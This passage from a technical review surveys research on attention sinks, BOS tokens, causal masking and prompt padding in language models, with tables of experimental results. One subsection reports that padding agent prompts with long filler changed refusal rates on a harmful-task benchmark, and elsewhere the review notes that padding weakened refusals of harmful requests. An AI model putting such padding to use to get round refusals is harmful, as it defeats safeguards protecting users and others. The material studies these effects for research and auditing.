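The gain averages 0.014 in Llama-3.2-3B, 0.015 in Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.018 in Mistral-7B, which is less than 2% of the variance, although the highest value for a single head, in Mistral, is 0.24. In a Llama model, random tokens gave about the same average as natural text, so the leakage doesn't depend on content.

To find its source, they removed the causal mask so that every token could attend to the whole text. The denominator then has the same number of terms for every query. They attribute any remaining leakage to the residual stream, because the vectors entering a layer can already contain positional information from earlier layers. The amount of leakage they attribute to the mask depends on how they average, as the table shows.

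| Model | Mask's share, all heads and positions | Mask's share, first five positions | Mask's share, averaged layer by layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% | 62% | 38% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 91% | 80% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 49% | 34% |

These percentages are rough. They assume that the effects of the two sources add together, and they come from removing the causal mask from models trained with it, which changes the activations in every layer. The paper also defines the regression on scores before the softmax, which the denominator in the same layer cannot affect. If the measurements follow that definition, removing the mask lowered the leakage by changing what earlier layers had computed. The algebra still shows that the denominator carries a trace of position, but the experiment does not establish how much it contributes to the leakage.

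The leakage is concentrated at the start of the text. In Llama-3.2-3B, $\Delta R^2$ is about 0.30 for queries at the first five positions, 0.08 for the next seven and 0.03 for the thirteen after that. Beyond the first 25 tokens, it stays below 0.02. Placing a couple of dozen visible tokens before a short prompt would therefore move the prompt out of the region where absolute position matters most. They should have less effect, at least by this route, on a prompt that already follows a long conversation. A uniform offset doesn't move anything out of that region, because the region depends on how many tokens come before, not on their position IDs.

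The causal mask can supply order on its own. Ruscio and colleagues cite earlier work in which causal models trained without position encoding could still solve sequence tasks. The mask's influence also builds up over layers. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2025 analysis by Wu and colleagues, which found that causal masking biases attention towards earlier tokens because the vectors that deeper layers read for those tokens contain more and more context.

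### How a sink forms

Part of the leakage through the residual stream comes from the first token. In Llama-3.2-3B, Ruscio and colleagues replaced the BOS embedding, the vector that enters the first layer, with that of a random token. With the causal mask removed, this reduced the remaining leakage at the first five positions by 40%. The first token has this effect because later tokens attend to it heavily.

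Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, traced how Llama models turn the first token into a sink within two layers, even without BOS:

1. The causal mask forces the first token to give all its attention to itself, so each head outputs that token's own value vector. For later tokens, a head outputs a mixture of several tokens' values.
2. The values in a mixture point in different directions and partly cancel, so the mixture tends to be shorter than a single value. Its direction also varies more from one text to another.
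3. The feed-forward networks in the first two layers respond to this difference. They turn the first token's residual stream into a very long vector that points in almost the same direction whatever the token is.
4. Each later layer normalizes its input, which removes the length of the vector but keeps its direction. The first token therefore has nearly the same key in every text, and training can shape the queries of later tokens to match it.

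Peng and colleagues put the second step into a formula. In their simplified model, every value vector has length 1 and the same cosine $\alpha$ with a common direction, and is otherwise random. If a token spreads its attention with weights $p_j$, the expected squared length of the output is

$$\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_j p_j^2.$$

For the first token, the only weight is 1, so the length is 1. For a token that attends equally to four tokens, the squared weights sum to 1/4. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the squared length is 0.44, so the length is about 0.66.

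Measurements show the same trend. In Llama-3.1-8B without BOS, the average length of the first layer's attention output is 0.87 for the first token, 0.82 for the second, 0.66 at position 8 and 0.59 at position 64. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the average lengths for the first two tokens differ by only 0.01. Length alone would hardly distinguish them, so the steadier direction of the unmixed output probably matters too.

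In the third step, the BOS vector grows sharply. Ruscio and colleagues measured its length in Llama-3.2-3B as 1.1 on entry, 20 after the first layer and 594 by the sixth, about 14 times the typical length of a vector in the middle of a text. Most of that length comes from a few coordinates with very large values, which researchers call massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition from earlier work, under which a model has massive activations if its largest activation exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median.

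Owen and colleagues tested what these values do by overwriting them at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero in Llama-3.2-1B raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 9.07 to 6,249, but replacing them with their average over other texts left it at 9.07. The model therefore depends on the values being present, though they carry almost no information about the particular text. Not every model depends on them. Zeroing them raised perplexity only from 5.49 to 5.52 in Gemma-3-12B and made no difference in OPT-6.7B.

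Massive activations and sinks usually occur together, but a model can have one without the other. Peng and colleagues trained models that reserve a few coordinates of the residual stream for the first token. These models formed strong sinks, but their activations were much smaller than those in ordinary models.

### Forcing a sink elsewhere

If the first token becomes a sink because it attends only to itself, any other token should become one under the same restriction. Kiya and colleagues tested this in five models, using texts of 64 tokens without BOS. They forced the 16th token to attend only to itself in every layer, then measured the sink rate, the share of heads that give a token more than 30% of their attention on average. In Llama-3.2-3B, the sink rate of the 16th token rose from 0.1% to 74%. It reached 84% in Llama-2-7B, 51% in Qwen2-7B and 47% in Pythia-1B, but only 15% in Mistral-7B.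 Consistent with the two-layer account, restricting the change to three early layers produced at least 90% of the full effect, while changing only middle or late layers did almost nothing.

The first token's position ID has little to do with the attention sink. When Kiya and colleagues gave the first token's key a random later position ID, the sink rate in Llama-3.2-3B fell only from 92.2% to 91.3%. An offset can therefore change rounding errors in attention to the first token, as the previous section described, without removing the sink.

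They also separated the effect of a token attending only to itself from the effect of its value staying unmixed. In a text that repeats a single word, every token has the same value vector, so averaging the values changes nothing even when attention is spread over many tokens. With such a text, massive activations appeared at every position in Llama-3.2-3B. When a different word was inserted, the tokens before it kept their massive activations and the ones after it lost them. The results were similar in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B but weak or inconsistent in Mistral and Pythia. In the Llama and Qwen models, massive activations therefore appear to depend on the value being unmixed rather than on the token attending only to itself.

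Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, ran the opposite experiment. At a single layer, they let BOS attend to the whole prompt, so its value became a mixture. The sink weakened in the layers above, and attention shifted towards tokens with content. This change is in the direction the account predicts, but the edit also makes BOS different for every prompt, so the experiment does not isolate mixing as the cause.

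If a mask hides everything before a token, that token attends only to itself and, given these results, should become a new sink. Correctly masked left padding has this effect on the first real token, which is why the padding can leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A mask in the middle of a text can also create a sink by accident.

### What sinks are for

Attention weights must sum to one, so a head can't attend to nothing. When no token is useful to it, it has to attend to one that has little effect. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that works this way. The head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to BOS. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and BOS has the shortest, so the head makes a large change after an apostrophe and almost none elsewhere.

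Barbero and colleagues argue that attending to the sink protects the model from over-mixing. Each attention step averages information from several tokens. Repeated averaging makes the tokens' vectors more alike, until the model loses the distinctions between them. A head that attends to the sink contributes little to the averaging.

They support this with an upper bound on how far a small change to one token can spread. The bound multiplies the attention weights along each path that information can take through the layers from that token to another, then adds up the products. Attention that goes to the sink is unavailable to content tokens, so the products for paths between content tokens are smaller. More layers and longer texts create more paths, so Barbero and colleagues expected stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts.

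Both predictions held. Among models with 120 million parameters, those trained on texts of 128 tokens developed almost no sink, while those trained on longer texts developed a clear one. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with more than 80% of their attention on BOS rose from 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model to 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. Other differences between small and large models could produce the same trend, so it supports the proposed purpose of sinks but doesn't prove it.

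In their most direct test, they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and compared how far the change spread with and without BOS. It spread much further without BOS. But Owen and colleagues found that removing BOS raises Gemma 7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 6.4 to about 311 million. This weakens the test, because the model can no longer predict language without BOS, and the wider spread may be a symptom of that breakdown instead of a sign of what the sink normally prevents.

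Removing the heads while keeping the token gives better evidence that sink heads are often idle. Sok and colleagues deleted the heads that attended most to BOS. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, Gemma-3-4B's average accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell only from 64.8% to 64.1%. At 25%, Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 67.3% to 63.1%, though its perplexity rose from 7.7 to 20.6. A model can depend heavily on having a sink even though many of the heads that use it contribute little.

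### Removing BOS

Removing BOS harms some models far more than others. The table combines sink rates from Peng and colleagues, who used texts of up to 64 tokens, with perplexities on Wikipedia text from Owen and colleagues, who used 4,096 tokens.

| Model | Sink rate of the first token with BOS | Sink rate of the first token without BOS | Perplexity with BOS | Perplexity without BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
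| Llama-3.2-1B | 90% | 79% | 9.07 | 9.07 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96% | 90% | 7.26 | 7.28 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 87% | 2% | 4.99 | 5.00 |
| Gemma-7B | not measured | not measured | 6.40 | 311 million |
| Gemma-2-2B | not measured | not measured | 8.05 | 57.14 |
| Gemma-3-4B | not measured | not measured | 6.88 | 8.47 |
| Gemma-3-12B | not measured | not measured | 5.49 | 14.35 |

When BOS is removed, Llama models keep their sink, and their loss barely rises on long texts. On the short texts, loss rose by 0.10 nats per token in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.13 in Llama-3.1-8B, or about 11% and 14% in perplexity. The increase probably falls mainly on the first few dozen tokens, so averaging over thousands of tokens hides it. The long-text result is therefore not a reliable guide for tests on short prompts.

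Training seems to explain much of the contrast between Llama and Gemma. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with different uses of BOS. When BOS always came first in training, removing it eliminated the sink and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. When BOS instead marked the start of each document within a packed sequence, and tokens could attend only within their own document, removing it lowered the sink rate from 83% to 50% but raised the loss by only 0.01. Models trained without BOS used the first token as a sink, whatever that token was. Gemma's collapse resembles the case in which BOS always came first.

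Mistral fits neither pattern, because its sink at the first token disappears and its perplexity stays the same. Peng and colleagues attribute this to sliding-window attention, in which each token can attend only to a limited number of recent tokens. On their account, BOS was often outside the window during training, so the model learned other ways to switch heads off. Peng and colleagues did not test this explanation by training matching models with and without a window.

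Alternatively, Mistral's sink may move to another token when BOS is missing. Owen and colleagues still found massive activations in Mistral without BOS, and zeroing them raised perplexity from 5 to 1.8 million. Massive activations often occur on punctuation and words with little meaning, as well as on the first token. If the sink moves to one of these later tokens, a metric that measures only the first position would miss it.

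Qwen models have no BOS to remove, and their sink forms on the first token of the text, so the sink's content varies with that token. Ruscio and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5-3B 300 prompts that were identical except for a random first token, and examined the output of sink heads at position 64. The identity of the first token explained 91% of the variance along the main direction of one head's output and 86% for another, but only 17% for a third. All three heads were in layer 5, and the analysis did not work for deeper heads. Still, any token placed in front of a Qwen prompt can change the output of some heads, even if the prompt's original first word remains in the text. In Llama, an edit that leaves BOS in front avoids this.

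### Moving and repeating BOS

Kiya and colleagues swapped BOS with the 16th token and measured the sink rate at both positions. They found that both the BOS token and the first position can create a sink.

| Model | First token, before the swap | First token, after the swap | BOS as the 16th token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93% | 92% | 76% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99% | 89% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 98% | 17% | 64% |

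In the Llama models, BOS created a second sink without removing the original one. The two rates can add up to more than 100% because a head can give over 30% of its attention to each. In Mistral, most of the sink moved with BOS. Ruscio and colleagues found much the same when they moved BOS to position 8. In Llama-3.2-1B, BOS received up to 92% of a head's attention, and the ordinary token now at position 0 still received up to 59%. In Mistral, BOS received up to 94%.

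An accidental second BOS, which chat templates can produce, also creates a second sink. Peng and colleagues measured how repeating the first token up to eight times affects the loss on texts of up to 64 tokens. They repeated BOS in one condition, and in the other they removed BOS and repeated the first token of the text. They left the repeated tokens out of the loss.

| Copies of the first token | Llama-3.1-8B, BOS | Llama-3.1-8B, text token | Llama-3.2-1B, BOS | Llama-3.2-1B, text token |
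|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 2.79 | 3.22 | 3.32 |
| 2 | 2.68 | 2.81 | 3.27 | 3.36 |
| 3 | 2.72 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 3.42 |
| 4 | 2.76 | 2.85 | 3.46 | 3.48 |
| 5 | 2.80 | 2.86 | 3.56 | 3.53 |
| 6 | 2.84 | 2.88 | 3.68 | 3.58 |
| 7 | 2.89 | 2.89 | 3.80 | 3.62 |
| 8 | 2.93 | 2.90 | 3.92 | 3.66 |

One extra BOS raises perplexity by about 2% in the larger model and 5% in the smaller one, and eight copies double it in the smaller model. Repeating an ordinary text token does less harm, and with eight copies both models have lower perplexity than with eight copies of BOS. The contrast is stronger in Mistral, where loss rises from 2.44 to 2.91 with eight copies of BOS but only from 2.39 to 2.44 with eight copies of the text token.

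The toy case suggests why repetition hurts. Identical tokens at the start of a text have identical values, so mixing doesn't change them and every copy can become a sink. Eight sinks with a score of 5 would hold 99.7% of the attention, leaving the four ordinary tokens 0.3% to share instead of 2.6%. Each copy would have only 12.5%, so the sink rate, with its threshold of 30%, would be zero. Peng and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the sink disappears from Llama and Mistral models when the input consists of repeated first tokens. The threshold may partly explain this finding, since attention split equally among many sinks can leave each one below it.

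### Does the sink survive without BOS?

Unlike the other groups, Ruscio and colleagues report that putting an ordinary token first suppresses the sink. When they replaced BOS with a random uncommon token in Llama-3.2-1B, less than 5% of attention went to the first token. They conclude that the sink depends on the BOS token. But Peng and colleagues deleted BOS from the same model and found a sink rate of 79%.

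The difference in metrics makes the conflict worse. Ruscio and colleagues report the average attention from the head that attends most to the first token, while Peng and colleagues count the heads that give it more than 30% of their attention. If even the strongest head gives less than 5%, that count should be zero.

The difference in intervention probably isn't the explanation either. Replacing BOS with a rare token could have a different effect from deleting it and letting a normal word come first. But Kiya and colleagues also tested a random first token followed by repeats of another random token, and found a sink rate of 77% in Llama-3.2-3B. Ruscio and colleagues measured 59% at position 0 after moving BOS away, which is hard to explain if an ordinary first token can't be a sink.

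The two results could differ because they come from different layers. Peng and colleagues give sink rates for the whole model and for the model without its first one, two or three layers, so subtraction gives the rate in each early layer. In Llama-3.2-1B without BOS, the rate is about zero in the first two layers and almost 100% in the third. With BOS, it is about 64% in the first layer and almost 100% in the second. BOS therefore acts as a sink from the first layer, while an ordinary token becomes one only after two layers. Ruscio and colleagues computed their metric for each layer but did not say which layer their 5% figure came from. If it came from one of the first two, the results agree.

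This is a conjecture, and their Mistral figures raise further doubts. With BOS in place, the strongest head gave the first token only 27% of its attention, although Kiya and colleagues found 98% of heads above 30%. The texts were longer, at 256 tokens instead of 64, but that may not explain such a large gap. The value after the replacement is "below 40%", which does not establish a drop from 27%. For Llama models, the evidence on balance suggests that the sink survives without BOS from the third layer on. For Mistral, all three groups find that the position-zero sink depends mostly on BOS.

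### Designs that weaken the sink

Gated attention gives some newer models another way to switch a head off. A learned gate scales the head's output, so the head can contribute nothing wherever it attends. Peng and colleagues trained models of about a billion parameters with and without the gate. After 100 billion tokens, the sink rate was 86% in the ordinary model and 2% in the gated one. Their average accuracy on five benchmarks was almost the same, at 61.58% and 61.56%, and the gated model did about two points better on a sixth. Models therefore need some way to limit what their heads contribute, but they can do it without a sink.

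A different approach builds the sink into the softmax. Sok and colleagues cite a 2023 proposal by Miller to add a constant to the denominator, which lets the weights on real tokens sum to less than one:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{c + \sum_{m \le i}\exp(s_{im})}.$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the score and $c$ is the constant. Owen and colleagues tested a related design that gives each head an extra learned key and value. In GPT-2, this removed the massive activations, and the extra key received much of the attention. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the massive activations remained, and attention returned to BOS after the sixth layer. A built-in sink therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will stop using the first token. Kiya and colleagues name Qwen3-Next and OpenAI's gpt-oss as recent models whose designs reflect the effort to reduce sinks.

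These designs should make a model less sensitive to which token comes first, but they don't turn extra visible tokens into a uniform offset. If a constant $c$ of 148.4 replaces the sink's term in the toy case, adding 100 tokens still reduces the combined share of the four original tokens from 2.6% to 1.6%. A gated head's denominator grows in the same way, although its gate can limit the effect on the output.

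If a sliding-window layer lets each token attend to only the last 1,000 tokens, the softmax denominator never has more than 1,000 terms. Once the window is full, adding tokens in front of the prompt adds no terms, and the first token of the sequence is out of view. Many models alternate such layers with ones that attend to the whole text. Peng and colleagues cite work on these hybrids that found a position-zero sink in the full-attention layers but none in the sliding-window layers. An edit to the start of a long text can therefore act directly on only some of a hybrid's layers, and it reaches the others through the residual stream.

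## Padding placed before a prompt

Visible padding moves a prompt to later positions and competes with it for attention. It also adds content of its own, even if that content is unrelated to the task. In experiments, its effects range from almost none to a complete breakdown of the output, depending on the model and what the padding contains.

### Unmasked pad tokens

Himelstein and colleagues tested ten chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. They first measured how far up to 128 unmasked pads move a model's activations. If $x^l$ is the activation at layer $l$ without padding and $x^l_{(k)}$ is the activation with $k$ pads, the similarity for one prompt in a model with $L$ layers is

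$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\cos\left(x^l, x^l_{(k)}\right).$$

A value of 1 means that padding did not change the activation's direction in any layer. They averaged this value over 128 ordinary instructions. To measure text quality, they compared the models' answers to 128 questions with reference answers, scoring both shared words and similarity of meaning.

| Models | Similarity of activations | Quality of the text |
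|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B and 13B, Qwen-1.8B | large drop | drastic drop from four pads on |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | large drop | severe drop |
| Qwen-7B | smaller drop | severe drop |
| Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | smaller drop | smaller drop |
| Gemma 2B and 7B | little change | high throughout, sometimes better than without pads |

In Qwen-7B, the text can be badly damaged even when activations change only moderately, so the similarity score does not reliably indicate how damaged the output is.

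With up to four padding tokens before the question "Are you a human?", Llama-2-7B sensibly replies that it is a computer program. With eight it returns nothing, and with sixteen it produces digits and fragments of German. Himelstein and colleagues conclude that a single meaningless token can destabilize a model, but in this example, as in the quality scores, several were needed to disrupt the output.

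They also checked whether padding reduces the separation between harmful and harmless prompts that earlier work had found in activation space. They measured this with the silhouette score. A prompt's score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is its average distance to its own group and $b$ is its average distance to the other group. Scores are near 1 for compact, well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. The score fell slightly in most models but had no clear relation to the number of pads. Activations can therefore move a long way without the groups merging, for example if padding moves all prompts in much the same direction.

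Himelstein and colleagues tested only Llama-3.1-8B for social bias, using BBQ, a set of questions that invite stereotyped answers. Bias about age tended to fall as they added pads. When the context didn't determine the answer, bias about physical appearance rose as they added up to 16 pads, then fell as they added more. Padding also weakened this model's refusals of harmful requests.

The bias results are hard to separate from noise. One item describes a grandson and grandfather trying to book a cab, and asks who was not comfortable using the phone. The right answer is that there is not enough information to tell. Across nine amounts of padding from 0 to 128, the model chose the grandfather five times, the grandson once and the right answer three times, in no clear order. Rounding alone can flip individual answers, so changes on a single item are not evidence of a padding effect. Averages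 over a benchmark are steadier, but Himelstein and colleagues did not include a run that changed only rounding. With many categories, some will also rise or fall by chance.

### What kind of input a pad is

Differences between pad tokens may partly explain the differences between models. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* notes that most language models have no pad token by default, and its example code reuses the end-of-sequence token. *1.5-Pints Technical Report* (2024), which describes a small language model, calls this substitution a common mistake because it gives a model the wrong signal about when to stop. The report recommends including a pad token from the start of training instead. Hugging Face's *Llama 2* documentation tells users to add a new pad token and recommends setting its vector to zero. Himelstein and colleagues do not specify which token they used as the pad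 in each model.

A pad that the model has never learned from can cause trouble anywhere in an input. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched for such under-trained tokens, which can lead to garbled text. They looked for tokens with unusual vectors, such as very short ones, then prompted the model to repeat each candidate. They counted a token as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1% in every such prompt. Typically, 0.1% to 1% of a model's vocabulary met this criterion. They report that many models also include untrained special tokens, including pads. But some special tokens that they expected to be untrained had apparently appeared in training, probably because web pages and code about language models contain them as ordinary text. Whether a pad is under-trained therefore depends on the model.

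The zero vector that Hugging Face recommends for Llama 2 allows an exact calculation. Llama 2's layers have no additive constants, so a zero vector at the start of the sequence produces a zero query, key and value. It can attend only to itself and to other zero pads, so attention adds nothing to it. The feed-forward network adds nothing either, and the vector stays zero through every layer. When a later token attends to the pad, the score is therefore exactly 0, which contributes $e^0 = 1$ to the softmax sum. With $k$ such pads, and $s_{ij}$ for the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ of the prompt, the attention weight becomes

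$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{k + \sum_{m \le i}\exp(s_{im})}.$$

This is the softmax with a built-in constant from the previous section, with $k$ as the constant, except that the model had no chance to adapt to it in training. An ordinary softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so training doesn't fix their overall level. Suppose a head gives five real tokens the same score. Without pads, each gets a fifth of the attention whether the score is 5 or −5. With four zero pads, the real tokens together keep 99.5% of the attention if their score is 5, but only 0.8% if it is −5. If a model has many heads with strongly negative scores, a few pads could suppress their output, which might explain a collapse at four to eight pads. This is a conjecture, because it depends on which pad Himelstein and colleagues used and on the level of the scores in Llama 2.

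A reused end-of-sequence token would act differently. Identical copies of it at the start could form several competing sinks, as repeated BOS tokens do.

### How much of the effect is position

All ten models use RoPE, so raising every position ID by eight should change their output only through rounding. The higher IDs therefore almost certainly did not cause Llama-2-7B's empty answer. Adding eight to the position IDs without inserting pads would test this directly, but Himelstein and colleagues did not run that comparison.

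Pads also move the start of the prompt to a later position in the sequence and dilute attention, as ordinary words would. A control that replaced the pads with neutral text of the same length would therefore help separate the effect of displacement from that of the pad's strangeness. Himelstein and colleagues had no such control, so their results show the overall effect of unmasked pads but not how much of it is due to position. This matters less for their practical purpose, since a developer who forgets the attention mask causes all of these changes at once.

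In the earlier experiments, removing BOS from Gemma-7B's input destroyed its ability to predict text, yet the chat version of the same model remains stable when pads are added. If the pads went before BOS, as they normally do with left padding, then Gemma depends much more on having BOS in the sequence than on having it first.

### Ordinary text as padding

A multiple-choice experiment compared different contents, which the pad study did not. Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, asked five models to find the one misspelled sentence in a list of Korean sentences. They tested each of 30 misspelled sentences 1,000 times at every list length, with newly drawn and shuffled alternatives. Accuracy dropped as the list grew from 4 to 100 options, especially when the alternatives included difficult sentences. With those sentences included,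 accuracy fell from 97% to 72% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 93% to 21% for HyperCLOVAX-Think, a Korean model with 14 billion parameters.

A prompt with 100 options is also longer than one with 4, so the drop could come from length alone. Lee and Son tested this by padding both the 4-option and the 100-option prompts. With easy alternatives, 4-option prompts average 262 tokens and 100-option prompts average 2,390. Padding raised the 4-option prompts to between about 1,900 and 2,900 tokens, roughly the length of the unpadded 100-option prompts. The padding was a Korean text about astronomy, an English version of it, rows of symbols or a list of meaningless Korean entries. Each type was placed before the prompt in some runs and after it in others.

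Length was not the main problem for most of the models. In the harder version with 100 options, padding lengthened the prompts from about 3,100 tokens to between 4,700 and 5,700, but it never lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points. The 25 points the model lost as the list grew must therefore come mainly from having to choose among a larger number of similar sentences.

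Certain kinds of padding strongly affected two Korean models, HyperCLOVAX and EXAONE 4.0. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 100 easy options in whichever placement gave the worse result.

| Padding | Average prompt length | HyperCLOVAX | EXAONE | A.X 4.0 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean prose | 5,010 tokens | −9.4 | −5.0 | −1.3 | −1.1 |
| English prose | 4,344 tokens | −48.2 | −19.1 | −1.9 | +1.4 |
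| Symbols | 4,772 tokens | −15.5 | −5.2 | −0.4 | +0.9 |
| Meaningless Korean list | 4,016 tokens | −1.9 | −6.8 | +0.1 | +0.9 |

Padding with English prose reduced HyperCLOVAX's performance far more than Korean prose on the same subject, even though the English made the prompt shorter, so length cannot explain the difference. An experimenter who used only the English text would have concluded that HyperCLOVAX cannot handle a 4,000-token prompt, even though lengthening the prompt with the meaningless list had almost no effect.

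The size of the English effect is less certain. In a closer analysis of the same condition, Lee and Son report 64.9% accuracy with padding and 80.0% without it, a drop of 15 points instead of 48. The two figures could both be right if the closer analysis used the less harmful placement, in which case the same text at the same length lowered accuracy about three times as much in one place as in the other. With English padding, the model also chose one of the first 20 options 34% of the time, up from 22%, so some of its errors come from defaulting to early options.

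### Long padding in agent tasks

Agents, which are models that work through multi-step tasks by calling software tools, often accumulate far longer contexts than these. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded the prompts of four agents with up to 200,000 tokens. They tested the agents on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks and benign counterparts that uses simulated tools. They chose the easiest versions of the tasks, which give step-by-step instructions and name the first tool to use, so that the models would be capable of doing them.

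They compared padding made of random tokens, unrelated fiction, encyclopedia and textbook passages related to the task's category, and descriptions of other tasks. In most runs the padding came after the task. For two models, they also put random tokens between the system prompt (the developer's opening instructions) and the task. This placement is close to prefix padding but leaves the first token of the sequence unchanged. The table gives the results for random tokens after the task.

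| Model | Score on benign tasks | Refusal rate on harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | from 80% to 40% at 200,000 tokens | from about 5% to about 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | sharp drop between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, zero at 200,000 | from about 80% to between 10% and 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 10 points lower at the longest padding | slightly lower at first, then a jump near the model's limit |
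| GPT-5 | stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested beyond | high throughout |

The range for Grok reflects an inconsistency in the paper. The abstract reports a final rate of about 10%, but according to the results section the rate fell by half.

Padding did not affect safety uniformly, since refusals rose in GPT-4.1-nano and fell in Grok. Refusal rates are also hard to interpret when the agent is failing at its tasks. Grok refused less often, but its scores on harmful and benign tasks both collapsed. GPT-4.1-nano refused more often while also failing more benign tasks, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some refusals. With 800,000 tokens of padding, GPT-4.1-nano refused less often than with 200,000 but performed even worse.

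The content of the padding also affected GPT-4.1-nano's scores on harmful tasks, which were highest with fiction, followed by related passages, random tokens and descriptions of other tasks. The task descriptions contain competing instructions, so they are not neutral padding. Grok scored about the same with every kind of padding.

In both models that Hadeliya and colleagues tested with the two placements, padding before the task did less harm than padding after it. Because of the causal mask, only padding before the task can change the vectors of the task's tokens, so it should have done more harm if the main problem were damage to the model's representation of the task. Dilution doesn't explain the difference either, because both placements add the same number of terms to the softmax sum when the agent starts to respond. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest distance as the cause, because padding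 after the task separates the instructions from the point where the agent carries them out. Their experiment does not isolate distance, since the placement also determines whether the prompt ends with the task or with random tokens. They accessed all four models through commercial interfaces, so they could not set position IDs or exclude the effect of the providers' safety filters.

### Recall of training text

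The tokens before a prompt also affect how well a model can recite text from its training data. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-style models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch on 83 billion tokens. Most of the text came from educational web pages, and 2% came from public-domain books. The researchers cut the books into passages of 8,192 tokens, the full length of the models' context, and showed the models different groups of 500 passages between 1 and 128 times.

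To test recall, Xu and colleagues gave a model part of a passage and compared its continuation with the original. Their main measure, ROUGE-L, is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the original. Unrelated texts score about 0.18. The middle columns of the table show scores for 500-token continuations of prompts from the start of a passage. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which they replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each passage with unrelated book text during training and took the prompt from the start of the remaining original text.

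| Times seen in training | 1B model | 8B model | 8B model, first 4,000 tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.181 | 0.185 | 0.176 |
| 8 | 0.183 | 0.191 | 0.179 |
| 16 | 0.183 | 0.372 | 0.182 |
| 32 | 0.250 | 0.710 | 0.181 |
| 64 | 0.522 | 0.888 | 0.184 |
| 128 | 0.744 | 0.965 | 0.181 |

After 128 exposures, the 8B model could continue each of 248 passages for 8,000 tokens without error from a 50-token prompt. Recall dropped sharply when the prompt came from further into the passage. In one example, the 1B model reproduced a passage almost perfectly when prompted with its opening, but got only the first few tokens of the continuation right when the prompt began 128 tokens in. When the prompt began 2,048 tokens in, the model recalled scattered fragments and fell into repetitive sentences. Longer prompts improved recall but never fully restored it. At starting points of 64 and 128 tokens,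 the 8B model did no better than the 3B model.

Xu and colleagues skip the opening of the passage and give the model what follows, so the prompt lacks the text that preceded it in training. They call the starting point an offset, but it is neither padding nor a uniform offset. Because these models use RoPE, restoring the original position numbers would not bring recall back, so the missing text is the more likely cause of the loss. The prompt's first token also becomes the first token of the input, so it probably acts as an attention sink, which it did not do in training.

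When the prompt was taken from the very start of a passage, the two smaller models recalled less as the prompt got longer, while the 8B model's recall stayed high. Missing context does not explain this drop, because such a prompt reproduces the training conditions at any length. A longer prompt makes the model recite text from deeper in the passage, so the smaller models seem to have memorized the openings best.

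To test whether the special token at the start of each passage cues recall, Xu and colleagues trained another 1B model with that token masked. It recalled openings as well as the unmasked model did, and from 50 tokens into a passage its ROUGE-L score was up to 8% higher. Recall therefore doesn't require the special token, but an attention sink at the first position could still play a part, since Llama models can turn an ordinary first token into one.

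These results matter for memorization audits, which test whether a model will reproduce private or copyrighted text. Most earlier audits took their prompts from the beginnings of documents, where Xu and colleagues' models showed the strongest recall. An audit that starts elsewhere could miss passages that the model can recite for thousands of tokens. Auditors of commercial models usually do not know where a document appeared in the training sequences. If developers pack several documents together, a document may begin partway through the context, and its repeated copies may follow different text. Xu and colleagues always repeated a passage in the same place, so recall may decline less sharply in models trained on packed documents.

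A model may also have learned from a text it can't recite. When Xu and colleagues replaced the first 4,000 tokens, the 8B model's continuations matched the original no better than unrelated text would, even after 128 exposures. But its perplexity on the true continuation fell from 82 after one exposure to 3.6, so it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 28%. An audit that checks only the most likely continuation would miss this learning.

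The position of a fact in a training document can also affect how well a model later answers questions about it. *Where is the answer?* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on new documents struggled with questions about information from the middle or end. This weakness comes from training, so moving the question within the prompt probably would not remove it.

*Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) proposes an audit that varies the context around a prompt. For each pair of a prompt and its true continuation, the audit measures the continuation's probability with the prompt alone and then with surrounding context. It records whether adding the context leaves the continuation exposed, suppresses it or newly exposes it. Tracking individual pairs matters because an average could stay the same while some texts become easier to extract and others harder.

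## Hidden gaps and visible filler as tests of context length

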